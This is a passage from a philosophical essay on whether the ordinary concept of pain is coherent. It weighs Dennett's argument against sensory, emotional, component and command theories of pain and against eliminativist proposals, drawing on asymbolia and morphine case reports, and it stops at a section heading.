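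On the polyeidic view, the ordinary concept of pain would contain a real conflict if people could rate one pain as entirely bodily and entirely mental at the same time. Borg and colleagues lean towards a single scale instead, with "bodily" at one end and "mental" at the other, so people may change their minds from one occasion to the next without contradicting themselves. This fits the fact that hardly anyone notices a paradox when talking about a sore foot.

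However, telling the two ideas apart does not remove Dennett's contradiction, because both of his claims are about pain as an experience.

The ambiguity might still help explain what the patients say. A patient who says "The pain is still there" may mean that something is still wrong in their hip and that they can feel it, as one might report a stone in one's shoe. They could say this truthfully without believing they are in pain in the other sense. This would be a gentler version of the heroic line, because the patient would understand their own words and beliefs, and only the listener would have confused the two meanings.

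A nurse could check this by asking "Is there still a pain in your hip?" and then "Are you in pain?" If a patient answered yes and then no, the answers would be consistent with both the incorrigibility claim and the awfulness claim. Dennett's summary of the reports doesn't separate these answers. But patients who say that the pain is as intense as ever seem to be describing how it feels, so probably few of them are talking only about their hip.

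## Dividing pain into sensory, affective and motivational components

If a patient on morphine has a pain that is not awful, something other than awfulness must make it a pain. On component views, that something is one or more of the parts of pain. Many of these views draw on a division that Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey proposed in 1968 in an account of how the nervous system produces pain. Their account does not settle what the word "pain" means.

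### Melzack and Casey's dimensions

Forty-five researchers met in Florida in March 1966 to discuss the skin senses. Casey (2023), in *The introduction and current status of the multidimensional model of pain neurobiology*, recalls that the talks on pain did not treat its unpleasantness as an important variable. Most researchers thought of pain as a sensation like touch, with its own nerve fibres and its own target in the brain. They regarded the unpleasantness as a "reaction to pain" that followed an instant later. Introspection made this view easy to believe, since a toothache feels like a single thing that is hard to confuse with anything else.

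Melzack noticed that the gate control theory, which he had published with Patrick Wall, did not properly explain the unpleasantness of pain. He and Casey proposed that pain has several dimensions, which Melzack lists in The Psychologist as sensory-discriminative, motivational-affective and cognitive-evaluative. The sensory-discriminative system detects where a stimulus is, when it occurs and how strong it is. The motivational-affective system makes the experience unpleasant and drives the person to escape. The cognitive system involves attention, memory and expectation. This division combines the affective and motivational components and assigns at least part of secondary distress to the cognitive dimension, because worry depends on what a person thinks the pain means.

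Casey (1969), in *Toward a Neurophysiology of Pain*, explains how the systems might interact through the two routes that Dennett later called the new high path and the old low path. Signals on the high path travel faster, so the brain can use them to turn the slower, aversive signals up or down. Casey uses this to explain an experiment by Ivan Pavlov, in which dogs stopped showing pain when a harmful stimulus to one leg always preceded food. They still reacted normally to the same stimulus on another leg, so their brains must have registered which leg was stimulated in time to change the response.

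On the older theory, someone who senses a pain without being upset by it has what Casey calls "non-painful pain", which sounds like a contradiction. On the new model, brain damage or surgery may impair the motivational-affective system but spare the sensory one. The model also allows for the reverse imbalance, as in some nerve disorders where a puff of air or a stroke with cotton causes excruciating pain.

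Casey writes that each of these processes is "necessary, but not sufficient, for normal pain experience and response". An ordinary burn involves all of them. Nobody claims that a patient with asymbolia has normal pain, but the model doesn't settle whether the patient has abnormal pain or none at all.

### Pain as the sensory component

The simplest component view identifies pain with its sensory component and treats unpleasantness as a frequent addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this view as a reply to Dennett. The patients recognise what they feel as pain although it does not trouble them, so the affective component can't be what makes an experience a pain. The entry adds that early psychologists who relied on introspection had reached the same conclusion before anyone knew about these patients.

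The stroke patient whom Ploner and colleagues tested with a laser showed the opposite dissociation, which also gives the view some support. Murat Aydede quotes further details in a review of Nikola Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. The man was articulate and cooperative, and he wanted to avoid the unpleasant feeling. But he rejected every description on a list the researchers gave him, which included "hot", "burning", "slight pain" and "intense pain".

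People with asymbolia call a sensation "pain" even though they don't find it unpleasant, while this man had an unpleasant feeling with no clear sensation and refused to call it "pain". Both cases suggest that people use the word based on the sensation. But the man also rejected "touch" and "warm", so he may have been unable to describe the feeling at all. Duval and Klein (2025) report in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* that many readers think he was in pain but could not locate it well.

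The sensory view avoids Dennett's contradiction by rejecting the awfulness claim. On this view, a patient whose pain has stopped being unpleasant is still in pain and is right to say so. The view is compatible with the incorrigibility claim but gives it no particular support, since believing that one has a sensation and having it are different states.

The sensory view keeps people's authority over whether they are in pain and the idea that a pain is felt in a part of the body, but it gives up the automatic connection between pain and suffering. A nurse who learned that a patient was in pain would still have to ask whether there was any suffering to relieve.

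### Pain as an emotion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gustafson argued in 2006 that pains are essentially emotions and that it is a mistake to understand them as sensory experiences. The entry describes a similar trend in pain science. People often have bad injuries without pain, or bad pain without an injury, so if pain were a perception of injury, it would be an unreliable one. Emotions vary in the same way, depending on what a situation means to someone. The neuroscientist A. D. Craig calls pain a "homeostatic emotion", roughly a feeling that drives an animal to keep its body in a healthy state.

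Anyone who holds that pain is an emotion still has to explain the role of the burning and throbbing. One could say that these sensations make the person aware of what the emotion is about, as the sight of a snarling dog does in fear. Someone who sees the dog's teeth but feels calm is not afraid. By the same reasoning, a person with asymbolia who feels burning in a finger but doesn't mind it at all is not in pain.

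The emotion view keeps the awfulness claim, at least in the weaker form that every pain is slightly unpleasant. It has to reject the incorrigibility claim or deny that patients who report pain that isn't unpleasant at all believe what they say. This conflict probably involves few patients, because most patients on morphine still find their pain somewhat unpleasant, and the emotion view agrees that they are in pain.

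A greater difficulty for the emotion view is that grief and nausea are unpleasant too. To distinguish pain from grief, its defenders must say that pain is about the body. To distinguish it from nausea, they probably have to mention how pain feels, which makes a sensory component necessary. The man with the stroke raises the same problem. If an unpleasant emotion is enough for pain, he was in pain when he rejected every pain word on the list. If the emotion must also have a definite location and quality, the emotion view is hard to distinguish from the view that pain needs both a sensory and an affective component.

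This view explains very well why pain matters to people, but it rejects the common idea that a pain is a sensation, and it implies that some calm adults are mistaken about their own experience.

### Feeling pain and being in pain

Grahek held that pain requires both a sensory and an affective component. His book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* distinguishes the two states in its title. Someone with asymbolia feels pain, because they have the sensation and recognise it, but they are not in pain, because the sensation does not hurt them or motivate them to act. Someone with an ordinary burn both feels pain and is in pain.

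This distinction would let Grahek keep a version of each of Dennett's two claims. Let C be the statement that someone believes they feel pain, S the statement that they do feel pain in Grahek's sense, and N the statement that they are in pain in Grahek's sense. As before, A is the statement that they are undergoing something awful. One could then hold:

- □(C → S): necessarily, anyone who believes they feel pain does feel it.
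- □(N → A): necessarily, anyone who is in pain is undergoing something awful.

Dennett would also need the premise that feeling pain guarantees being in pain, □(S → N), to infer A from C. Grahek denies this premise. The patient can be right about feeling pain while nothing awful is happening.

But both of Dennett's claims were about being in pain. A patient who believes they are in pain in Grahek's full sense is wrong if nothing awful is happening to them. So Grahek saves only the claim about feeling pain. Ordinary speakers also probably don't mean such different things by "I feel pain" and "I am in pain". If they don't, he has replaced one concept with two.

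Aydede objects that Grahek has not shown the affective component to be necessary for pain. The stroke patient shows at most that unpleasantness is not enough for pain. Asymbolia seems to show that pain can occur without unpleasantness, since Grahek accepts that patients with asymbolia feel pain and identify it correctly. Grahek could answer that unpleasantness is necessary for *being in* pain. That is true given his distinction between feeling pain and being in pain, but it follows from how he uses the phrase and not from anything he found out about the patients.

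Griffith and Kind (2024) make a related argument in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*. As Duval and Klein present it, the usual interpretation of asymbolia includes three claims: pain is complex, asymbolia involves only one of its parts, and this part is itself pain. These claims can't all be true if pain is essentially complex, because one part alone would not be pain, just as a wheel alone is not a car.

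Duval and Klein reply that pain may have no necessary and sufficient conditions. Pain may be like a biological species, whose members share a cluster of features because certain mechanisms keep them together. Nearly all humans have kidneys, but someone who has lost both and depends on dialysis is still human. Evolution, genes and development likewise keep the sensory and affective components of pain together, so an experience that lacks either one may still be a pain. The man with the stroke might therefore be in pain as well. Their view resembles Lewis's proposal that pain *normally* has certain causes and effects.

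Duval and Klein concede that the argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that pain has strict conditions and that people with asymbolia have pain. They concede too much, because someone who identifies pain with its sensory component can consistently hold both views. On the sensory view, the usual *experience* of pain is complex, but the pain is only one part of it.

### Damage that seems bad

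Michael Tye and David Bain also divide unpleasant pain into two parts, but they describe both as ways of representing the body. In Bain's version, an unpleasant pain is an experience that represents part of the person's body as damaged or under threat, and also represents this condition as bad. The unpleasantness consists in this second representation.

In *Pains that Don't Hurt*, Bain (2014) argues that this is the best explanation of asymbolia. He compares two existing explanations to failures of a security system. In Grahek's, the system detects the intruder but no alarm sounds. In Colin Klein's, which holds that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, the alarm sounds but nobody comes.

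Bain thinks that two explanations, that the patients' pain isn't unpleasant and that they don't care about their bodies, each account for only half of their behaviour. If their pain isn't unpleasant, that explains why they don't pull their hands away, but not why they ignore other dangers. One patient was nearly run over by a lorry although he recognised the sound of its horn. People who can't feel pain still try to avoid injury, so avoiding pain can't be the only reason to get out of the way. A lack of care for the body explains why the patient ignored the lorry. But if the patients' pain is as unpleasant as anyone's, it is hard to see why not caring about their bodies would stop them from minding it.

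Bain argues that people with asymbolia don't find pain unpleasant because they don't care about their bodies. Suppose two people see that a falling rock will break a vase, but only one of them cares about the vase. Only that person will be afraid. Similarly, someone with asymbolia can feel that their hand is being damaged, but the damage doesn't strike them as bad, so the pain isn't unpleasant.

The two explanations together cover more of the behaviour than either does alone. They have some trouble accounting for thirst, because one of Schilder and Stengel's patients apparently still got thirsty and drank. Bain suggests that the patients may have stopped caring about damage to their bodies while still caring about what their bodies need. This is possible, but he offers no independent evidence for it. He also calls his conclusions tentative, because the detailed case reports are old and few.

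Bain's account depends heavily on the notion of badness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how nerves could detect the badness of an injury as well as the injury itself. Tye answers that badness is an objective property, such as a tendency to cause harm. But people can recognise harm without caring about it. Bain himself points out that someone can believe a drought is damaging an orchid and not care about the orchid. So if badness is only a tendency to cause harm, it is unclear why not caring would stop someone from experiencing it. Bain needs a stronger sense of badness, in which an injury strikes a person as something to avoid.

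Tye and Bain both offer theories of *unpleasant* pain, which allow that some pains are not unpleasant. Tye writes of people "whose pains lack the affective dimension", and Bain accepts the patients' reports that they feel pain. Both thereby reject the awfulness claim, that all pains are unpleasant. But Bain adds that anyone who wants to keep this claim can apply the word "pain" only to the experience and its unpleasantness together. The patients would then be mistaken about feeling pain, but understandably, because they have an experience that would have been part of a pain if it had also been unpleasant.

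However Bain uses the word, an ordinary pain is still both a sensation and a form of suffering on his theory, though it is less simple than it seems.

### Pain as a command

Klein regards a pain as a command from the body to protect a particular part in a particular way. The pain of a sprained ankle, for instance, is an order to keep weight off it, not a description of the damage. On this view, pain is closely tied to the motivational component.

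Philosophers who think pain is a command argue that a description could not motivate anyone by itself. A person can learn from an X-ray that their ankle is damaged and walk on it anyway, whereas pain by itself seems to push them to act. The command view also fits what pain is for. In Aydede's summary, Grahek thinks pain has two functions, preventing injury and protecting an injured part while it heals. People born unable to feel pain keep hurting themselves, don't let their wounds heal, and mostly die before thirty. However, a description of damage could serve the same functions in a creature that cared about its body.

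According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klein holds that the sensory component of pain is a command to protect a body part, such as an ankle. He takes unpleasantness to be a further command, directed at the pain instead of the ankle. An ankle can therefore hurt without the pain being unpleasant, and Klein resolves the contradiction by rejecting the awfulness claim.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that patients with asymbolia are indifferent to their pain because they no longer care about their bodies, not because of the pain itself. On this account, they would still receive pain's command to protect the body, but it would no longer matter to them.

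Losing interest in the body explains well how someone could ignore the first command, but it explains less well why they would ignore the further one. A person who has stopped caring about their ankle may still want an unpleasant feeling to end, as Bain objected. Klein could reply that the patients also lack the further command. He would then agree with Bain that their pain is not unpleasant, but he would have to explain why losing interest in the body removes a command about the pain.

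Richard Hall, who argued earlier that pains need not be unpleasant, and Manolo Martínez think that pain both describes damage and commands the person to do something about it. On this view, one could say that pain in asymbolia includes the description but lacks the command. So someone can accept that pains involve commands without accepting Klein's verdict on the patients. Martínez's *Grahek-Style Imperativism* also sketches a command theory meant to preserve Grahek's main insights.

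On Klein's own view, pain is still linked to looking after one's body, and patients still have authority about whether they are in pain. As on the sensory view, pain doesn't necessarily involve suffering. Klein's view also fits a sprained ankle, which people can protect by keeping their weight off it, better than it fits a headache.

### Five cases and four verdicts

The verdicts in the table depend on the assumptions that the lobotomy patient still finds the pain unpleasant but has stopped worrying about it, and that the patient with asymbolia doesn't find it unpleasant at all. In the column for the view that pain needs both components, "in pain" has Grahek's full sense.

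| Case | Pain is the sensory component | Pain is an emotion | Pain needs both components | Pain is a protective command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burn | In pain | In pain | In pain | In pain |
| Patient on morphine who says the pain is as strong as ever but no longer bothers them | In pain | In pain only if some unpleasantness remains | In pain only if some unpleasantness remains; otherwise only feels pain | In pain if the command remains |
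| Lobotomy patient who has stopped worrying | In pain | In pain | In pain | In pain |
| Patient with asymbolia | In pain | Not in pain | Feels pain but is not in pain | In pain, but does not care about the command |
| Unpleasantness without a clear sensation | Not in pain | Perhaps in pain | Not in pain | Unclear, because the urge to avoid it has no definite place |

The four views agree about the burn, the lobotomy, and patients on morphine who still find their pain a little unpleasant, as the patients in the controlled experiments did. They differ on the asymbolia cases, one man with a stroke, and any patients on morphine who no longer find their pain unpleasant.

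### Four answers from one concept

Dennett could use the table as evidence for his position. The philosophers who defend these views all speak ordinary English, but they give different verdicts on the same patient, so the ordinary concept evidently doesn't specify which component is essential. This is especially clear with Bain, who can switch between his two uses of the word "pain" without changing anything else in his theory, so the choice looks like a decision about language.

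Some of the disagreement, though, is about what patients with asymbolia are like rather than about the concept of pain. Griffith and Kind list what various philosophers think these patients are missing. Grahek thinks it is the painfulness, Klein thinks it is the ability to care about the painfulness, and Bain thinks it is both. Better case reports might decide between these claims.

Even if everyone agreed that a patient had the burning sensation with no unpleasantness, they might still disagree about whether to call it a pain. As in Pitcher's debate, the ordinary concept may leave the case undecided, but that doesn't make it incoherent. Until the twentieth century, the woman who gave birth to a child was always the woman whose egg the child came from. Once doctors could transfer embryos, these could be two different women, and the ordinary concept of a mother similarly did not clearly determine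 which of them was the mother. Lawmakers had to decide, but this did not lead people to conclude that mothers had never existed.

If the concept of pain leaves such cases undecided, the component views have to give up the common belief that there is always a plain fact about whether someone is in pain. There is still such a fact with an ordinary burn, but in the rare cases there may be a fact about what the patient feels and none about whether it counts as pain.

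### Components that blur and divide

Component views also depend on pain having components to choose from. To the person in pain, the burn and its unpleasantness seem to be one thing. Casey now describes pain as a fusion of sensory and affective processes that people normally can't tell apart. In the hypnosis experiments, suggestions that weakened the sensation also made it less unpleasant. The philosopher Bennett Helm goes further, holding that a pain is a felt evaluation of what is happening in one's body, with no separable affective part.

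However, two features can be distinct even if they always occur together. Every note on a piano has both a pitch and a loudness, but a pianist can change one without the other. Similarly, suggestions in the hypnosis experiments could change pain's unpleasantness while leaving its intensity nearly the same. This is enough to distinguish the components, but it doesn't show that either can occur alone. The component views rely on the patient cases as evidence for that.

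Duval and Klein point out that even a good double dissociation shows only that the brain processes two things partly separately. One can accept that result without accepting that the two things are parts of pain.

The affective and motivational components may also be separable from each other. Casey and Lorenz, in *The Determinants of Pain Revisited*, write that the label "motivational-affective" caused conceptual problems for research, and they want researchers to identify more clearly what determines pain. The philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that unpleasantness and aversion can each occur without the other. Bain doubts this, partly because Corns allows that even unconscious states can be unpleasant and concedes that some of her examples are inconclusive. Aydede suspects that the two are closely connected. He conjectures that pain feels unpleasant because its signals reach parts of the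 brain that prepare the body to act, and that in asymbolia the signals don't reach those parts.

If unpleasantness and aversion can separate, Anna H. may have found the needle unpleasant and still had no urge to avoid it. In that case, she would not be a counterexample to the claim that every pain is at least slightly unpleasant. If Aydede is right, however, her lack of aversion is good evidence that the needle was not unpleasant.

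According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Norton Nelkin thinks that a pain has two necessary components, a sensation and a spontaneous judgment that the sensation signals harm to the body. He thinks unpleasantness and motivation are only contingently connected with pain.

Dividing pain into these components does not lead to a contradiction. It gives philosophers more candidates for what is essential to pain, and makes it less likely that ordinary speakers ever chose one of them. Few people can have a settled opinion about whether pain requires unpleasantness, aversion or a judgment of harm if they have never had to tell these apart. So it is hard for Dennett to show that the awfulness claim is part of their concept. It is just as hard for defenders of a component view to show that they are describing what people already meant rather than sensibly refining it.

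### A pain with no aversion left

Another problem for the sensory view is that it is unclear what would make a completely neutral sensation a pain. Casey wrote that strong stimuli "can hardly be considered painful" if they are not unpleasant or cause no aversion. In the same paragraph, he discussed lobotomy and asymbolia and took them to show that the motivational-affective dimension is essential to pain. The encyclopedia entry draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same patients, that pain can occur without unpleasantness. These cases may well show which component is missing, but they don't settle whether the remaining experience is a pain.

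If unpleasantness does not unite burning, throbbing and stabbing pains, something else must. Grahek, following Roger Trigg, believed that all pains share a distinctive sensory quality. In Aydede's account, this quality separates bodily pain from mental suffering, from unpleasant sensations that are not pains, and from sensations that merely resemble pain. These distinctions describe the role the quality would play without describing how it feels. People who attend to a headache and then to a burned finger may find no quality common to both except unpleasantness.

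The best evidence for such a quality is that people with asymbolia recognise it. They had felt and reacted to pain normally for many years before their brain damage, so they could compare it with ordinary pain. But in a 1948 study, two patients said repeatedly that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Duval and Klein, who quote the study, reply that the researchers got nearly every patient to acknowledge pain in some way at some point. They also think some confusion is natural in people whose pain no longer feels as it did before the stroke.

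Grahek thought that the sensation loses much of its significance once the unpleasantness has gone. He noted that the patients smile or laugh when doctors test them, and inferred that, for them, the sensation no longer represents damage. Aydede answers with the example of a driver who laughs at a sign warning of falling rocks in the middle of a desert, because the sign means danger and there is none. A patient who laughs at a pinprick might likewise recognise the sensation as one that means injury. In that case, what remains is at least connected with pain, and the patients have a better reason than habit for calling it pain.

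Someone who had asymbolia from birth would be a harder case. She would feel something whenever she burned or cut herself, and her parents would teach her to call it pain. She could report it accurately but would wonder why other people cried about it. The sensory view implies that she knows what pain feels like but has never suffered from it. Many people would probably say that she doesn't know what pain is. The patients with asymbolia had felt ordinary pain before their brain damage, so it is easier to believe that they were still using the word for the same thing.

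## Whether to keep, revise or abandon the concept

On component views, one or more parts of an experience make it a pain. Dennett instead recommends giving up every supposedly essential feature of pain and letting pain be whatever "natural kind" of state normally produces all the normal effects, if brain scientists ever find one.

### Leaving the question to brain scientists

Gold is the stock example of a natural kind. All gold has the same atomic structure, which explains why samples melt at the same temperature, so chemists can learn about all gold by testing a little of it. Things that weigh less than a kilogram also form a group, but studying one of them reveals little about the rest. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone discovered its structure. They thought of it as a heavy yellow metal, but the tiny particles that make some stained glass red are also gold,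 and pyrite, though yellow, is not.

Dennett proposes treating pain in the same way. Scientists would start from its normal effects, such as crying out, wanting relief and remembering the episode, and look for a brain state that normally produces them. If they found one, anyone in that state would be in pain, even if some of the effects were missing. Whether pains are always awful and whether people can be wrong about them would become questions for research. Dennett thinks scientists could then say whether general anaesthetics prevent pain and whether there are unfelt pains.

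He says that these discoveries would rest on a "somewhat arbitrary decision" about what pain is. Suppose a burn normally produces one state on the new high path of his chart and another on the old low path, and a patient on morphine has only the high-path state. The patient is in pain if scientists call the high-path state "pain", but not if they reserve the word for the combination. Both choices might support good predictions, and no further brain scan would show which was right. Mineralogists faced a similar choice when they found that what carvers called jade was two different minerals. They let the word cover both, but they could have kept it for one.

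Dennett expects some people to object that his theory covers only what he "illicitly" chooses to call pain. He replies that no theory could fit all our intuitions about pain, because they conflict. The strength of this reply depends on his argument that the intuitions conflict.

The proposal also relies on the ordinary concept, because scientists have to understand the everyday word "pain" to know which effects are the "normal effects" of pain. Dennett partly grants this. He says that an adequate theory must count normal human beings as feeling pain, and that this presupposes the "primacy, but not the integrity" of the ordinary concept. But scientists can reliably use the concept to identify cases such as burns, toothaches and broken legs, so it seems to work fairly well, even if the patient on morphine is a problem for it.

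He doesn't say what people should do if there is no natural kind to find.

### Hardcastle's two systems

The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle wants to replace everyday talk about pain as well. In *The Myth of Pain* (1999), she argues that people ordinarily think of pain as a simple sensation that is always conscious and always awful, whereas biologists have found many separable processes. She groups these into a sensory system, which monitors the body's tissues for damage, and an inhibitory system. The inhibitory system shuts the sensory system down when the person has to fight or flee, and strengthens its response once things are calm. Someone who escapes from a burning house might therefore not notice their burned hand until they reach the garden.

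Hardcastle proposes replacing the single everyday concept of pain with two, "pain" and "pain inhibition". Gligorov (2025) explains in *Eliminativism Redux* that the sensory system includes the pathways for both the sensation and its unpleasantness, while the inhibitory system lets attention, expectation and learning affect pain. Hardcastle doesn't want to get rid of most everyday words for mental life, but she considers our ways of discussing pain "broken beyond repair".

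Hardcastle's complaint is mainly that the ordinary concept is too simple. This is a weaker charge than Dennett's, because a word can be accurate without reflecting the mechanisms behind what it describes. Seeing a tree also involves many parts of the brain, but people who say they see a tree are making no claim about those parts. Likewise, someone who reports a toothache says nothing about how many systems produced it. Hardcastle has a stronger case if ordinary people believe that every pain is conscious and awful, but then she needs the same evidence about ordinary speakers that Dennett lacks.

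Jennifer Corns doubts that there are two systems. The brain regions that Hardcastle assigns to the inhibitory system include the thalamus and parts of the cortex, which also belong to her sensory system. This overlap is a real difficulty, because Hardcastle claims that the systems are anatomically distinct. Corns also objects that Hardcastle defines the purpose of the inhibitory system only by what it does to the sensory one. This objection seems less serious, since a car's brakes are a separate system from its engine even though they only slow down what the engine drives.

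Even if she is right about the biology, people could not use her new words to report pain as they use the old one. Someone with an aching hip can tell that it hurts, but not whether their sensory system is unusually active or their inhibitory system unusually weak.

### Dropping a word from science or from speech

*Why pain is not a natural kind* (Corns 2017) still describes pain as "a real and ubiquitous part of our everyday lives". A year earlier, in a reply to Dennett and Hardcastle, Corns had separated two kinds of eliminativism, following the philosopher Edouard Machery. Traditional eliminativists want people to drop a word from everyday speech because it refers to nothing, while scientific eliminativists want researchers to drop one because it doesn't help them explain or predict anything.

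The traditional argument has a simple form, which we can apply to witches:

1. By definition, a witch has magic powers.
2. Nobody has magic powers.
3. So there are no witches.

Pain would be defined as a state that is always awful and that nobody can be wrong about having. If no state meets both conditions, there are no pains.

Machery distrusts arguments of this form because they depend on how words refer. On one theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. On another, it refers to whatever people have been using it for since someone introduced it, even if their description is wrong. Gligorov mentions a survey by Machery and his colleagues in which Americans were much more likely than Chinese participants to favour the second theory. Corns thinks that even the description theory does not easily support eliminativism, because speakers can correct a description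 when they find that nothing fits it.

An argument for dropping a word from science needs evidence that the word is useless to scientists, not a theory of reference. Corns believes "pain" is useless to them. In her view, each pain results from its own mixture of mechanisms, which depends on the person and the circumstances. Researchers can therefore generalise reliably about the mechanisms but not about the pains. For example, a drug may reliably reduce inflammation while a pain that doctors class as inflammatory continues.

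Gligorov describes some of the supporting evidence. Neuroscientists have not found a brain area or network that responds only to pain. Patterns of brain activity differ between pain in internal organs and pain from heat, and also between people. In a 2016 experiment, sensations other than pain activated the supposed pain areas about as much in people born without working nociceptors as in other people.

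Corns holds that a word can be useless in science and still be very useful elsewhere. Her example is "Sunday mornings", a phrase people use to arrange brunch, describe a mood or say when they rest, though no scientist is likely to discover laws about Sunday mornings. People similarly use "pain" to ask for treatment or sympathy, know when to protect a limb, and warn others about something harmful. Corns points out that a person can even lie about being in pain, which would be hard if listeners learned nothing from the word.

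On this basis Corns argues that Dennett and Hardcastle at most give reasons for dropping the word from science. That seems right about Hardcastle, whose evidence concerns mechanisms, and about an argument in Dennett's earlier book *Content and Consciousness*. There he wrote that talk of pain is "essentially non-mechanical" and brain events are "essentially mechanical". He concluded that no brain event could be what people mean by pain, and in a related essay he concluded that the word "pain" does not refer. This would follow only if everything real had a mechanical explanation of its own, and Corns sees no reason to accept that.

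If the contradiction in the 1978 paper were really part of the ordinary concept, it would threaten everyday speech whether or not "pain" was useful to scientists. Corns agrees that people should drop a concept if revision can't remove its contradictions. She denies that the concept of pain is like this, because she thinks ordinary people believe that pains are typically awful and nothing stronger. Her distinction therefore doesn't answer Dennett's main argument by itself. The answer also depends on what ordinary people believe, which surveys have not settled.

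### Whether everyday speech would follow

Gligorov thinks that "pain" could not be dropped from science and kept in everyday talk. People expect someone who walks into a glass door to cry out, they explain a limp by a sore ankle, and they rub a bruise to relieve the pain. For Gligorov, this makes everyday talk about pain a theory that evidence can support or refute, just like a theory in neuroscience. If scientific categories are useful only when they pick out natural kinds, the same should be true of everyday ones.

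But everyday predictions can be useful without being precise enough for science. A gardener can predict that a neglected bed will fill with weeds, and can blame the weeds for a poor crop of carrots. Weeds are just plants that people don't want, so they aren't a natural kind in botany, but that is no reason for the gardener to stop using the word. In *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds*, Corns calls categories of this sort "promiscuous kinds", which she defines as extremely useful for prediction and explanation, though never in scientific generalisations. If pain is such a kind, Gligorov's argument fails.

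Gligorov's other argument is better. Doctors and patients share the word "pain". A patient describes where it hurts and for how long, and the doctor uses this description to find a cause and choose a treatment. If scientists replaced "pain" with terms that had no connection to the everyday word, doctors could no longer apply the research to what patients complain about. Patients would have to learn the new terms, so the change would spread to everyday speech. Gligorov quotes a similar view from Colin Klein, who writes in a review of a book by Corns that if everyday psychology and neuroscience differ mainly in rigour, "the two stand or fall together".

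Doctors often connect a patient's words with quite different scientific terms. When a patient says she is dizzy, the doctor works out whether the problem is in her inner ear or her blood pressure. Nobody expects "dizzy" to name one mechanism, and she can go on using the word after the diagnosis. Specialists could likewise talk about mechanisms among themselves and about pain with their patients. But they couldn't drop the word "pain" entirely, because they would still need to find out whether treatment had reduced the patient's pain.

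Gligorov doesn't want to eliminate the word from either domain. The everyday concept changes as people learn about their bodies. A patient who hears that arthritis is causing her knee pain, for example, may later explain a friend's knee pain the same way. Replacing the word wouldn't by itself change the concept, because people who said "shmain" but kept the same beliefs about it would still have the old concept.

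Gligorov cites an experiment with the opioid remifentanil as evidence that ideas can change pain. The drug gave about twice as much relief when people expected it to work, and less relief when they expected their pain to get worse. This shows that expectations affect how much something hurts, but not that anyone's concept of pain changed, because a person who expects a drug to work has a new belief about the drug. The arthritis example is more convincing, though learning what causes a pain is also different from changing one's mind about what pain is.

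### Explaining pain and explaining with it

Much of this disagreement comes from running several proposals together. Baetu, in *Pain in Psychology, Biology and Medicine*, separates three claims that people associate with eliminativism:

- Researchers should stop studying pain as people report it.
- People should give up the everyday explanations in which pain causes something else.
- Pain is not a natural kind.

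Baetu has some sympathy for dropping everyday explanations. Someone who pulls their hand off a hot stove naturally thinks the pain made them do it. But the hand can jerk back by reflex alone, so the pain apparently isn't needed. Someone who learns this has a reason to give up a belief about what pain does, but no reason to doubt that the stove hurt.

Baetu argues that in medicine, pain is mainly something for researchers to explain. They collect people's ratings of their pain, change one thing, such as the dose of a drug, and see whether the ratings change. As long as the ratings are valid and reliable, researchers can keep studying what people report even if every current explanation of it turns out to be wrong.

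Baetu takes the official definition of pain as a description that researchers can revise, not a list of conditions that every pain must meet. On this view, a patient who reports pain that isn't unpleasant gives researchers a reason to improve the description, just as doctors revise their description of a disease when they find a patient without one of the usual symptoms. This is a sensible attitude for researchers, but the word "unpleasant" will go on misleading people unless the association says that the definition allows exceptions.

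Whether pain is a natural kind is harder to settle. Baetu favours a theory from Melzack's later work, in which many different causes act on one widespread brain network that produces all pains. If that is right, pain could be both one kind and several, as diabetes is. All forms of diabetes involve poor control of blood sugar, so a careful diet is part of the treatment for each, but patients with different types respond differently to insulin. According to Gligorov, Coninx thinks that pains have no mechanism in common but that the systems behind them resemble each other like members of a family. On that view, too, "pain" could remain useful to scientists.

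Baetu argues against Corns that experimenters could never confirm that every pain has unique causes, because they have to compare people who are alike in some relevant way. Baetu adds that if Corns were right, the results of experiments that compare groups of people would be coincidences. This exaggerates her position, since she accepts that people share the same mechanisms and thinks that these mechanisms combine differently from one pain to the next. An experiment could therefore still reveal what a drug does to one mechanism.

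In an experiment by Kupers and colleagues, morphine helped patients with neurogenic pain but not those whose pain had no known cause. A doctor would want to know which type a patient had, and might learn little from the word "pain" alone. This gives some support to Corns's view that science should drop the concept of pain. But she also wants to drop categories of pain such as neurogenic pain, and the result is weak evidence against doing that.

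### Atoms and phlogiston

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that a burning object gave off a substance called phlogiston. But metals gain weight when they burn, and Antoine Lavoisier explained this by showing that burning uses up oxygen from the air. Chemists stopped talking about phlogiston because nothing in a fire did what phlogiston was supposed to do.

"Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut. Nineteenth-century chemists used atoms to explain why substances combine in fixed proportions, and many thought that atoms had no parts. In 1897 J. J. Thomson found that atoms contain electrons, and physicists later split the nucleus. People gave up the belief that atoms are indivisible, though they could have kept the old definition and concluded that there were no atoms. They did so because most of what chemists said about atoms was still true, such as that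 two atoms of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen to make water.

Pain is much more like the atom. We may have to give up the beliefs that pain is always awful and that people are never wrong about being in pain, but most of what we believe about pain would remain true. Burns would still hurt, rubbing a bruise would still help, and people in pain would still usually want it to stop. Despite his reputation as an eliminativist, Dennett would go on using the word "pain" for whatever state scientists find, much as physicists kept the word "atom".

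Pain is more like fire than like phlogiston or atoms, which chemists introduced to explain things they could observe. When chemists gave up phlogiston, they replaced an explanation of burning without concluding that nothing had ever burned. Some everyday beliefs about pain could still be abandoned, such as the belief that pain itself travels up the arm from a burned finger.

One could reply that doctors have also dropped words for things that patients really suffered from. They no longer diagnose "dropsy", because the swelling can come from a failing heart or diseased kidneys. But they still treat the swelling, and they call it "oedema". If "pain" were dropped in this way, people would need another word for the same thing.

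The survival of a word is weak evidence about the concept. Physicists could have chosen a new word for atoms once they knew that atoms had parts, and the chemistry would have been the same. Whether to keep a concept depends on whether the word referred to something real and how much of what people believed about it was right. Pain does well on both counts, even if Dennett is right about the patients on morphine.

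### What medicine and ethics would lose

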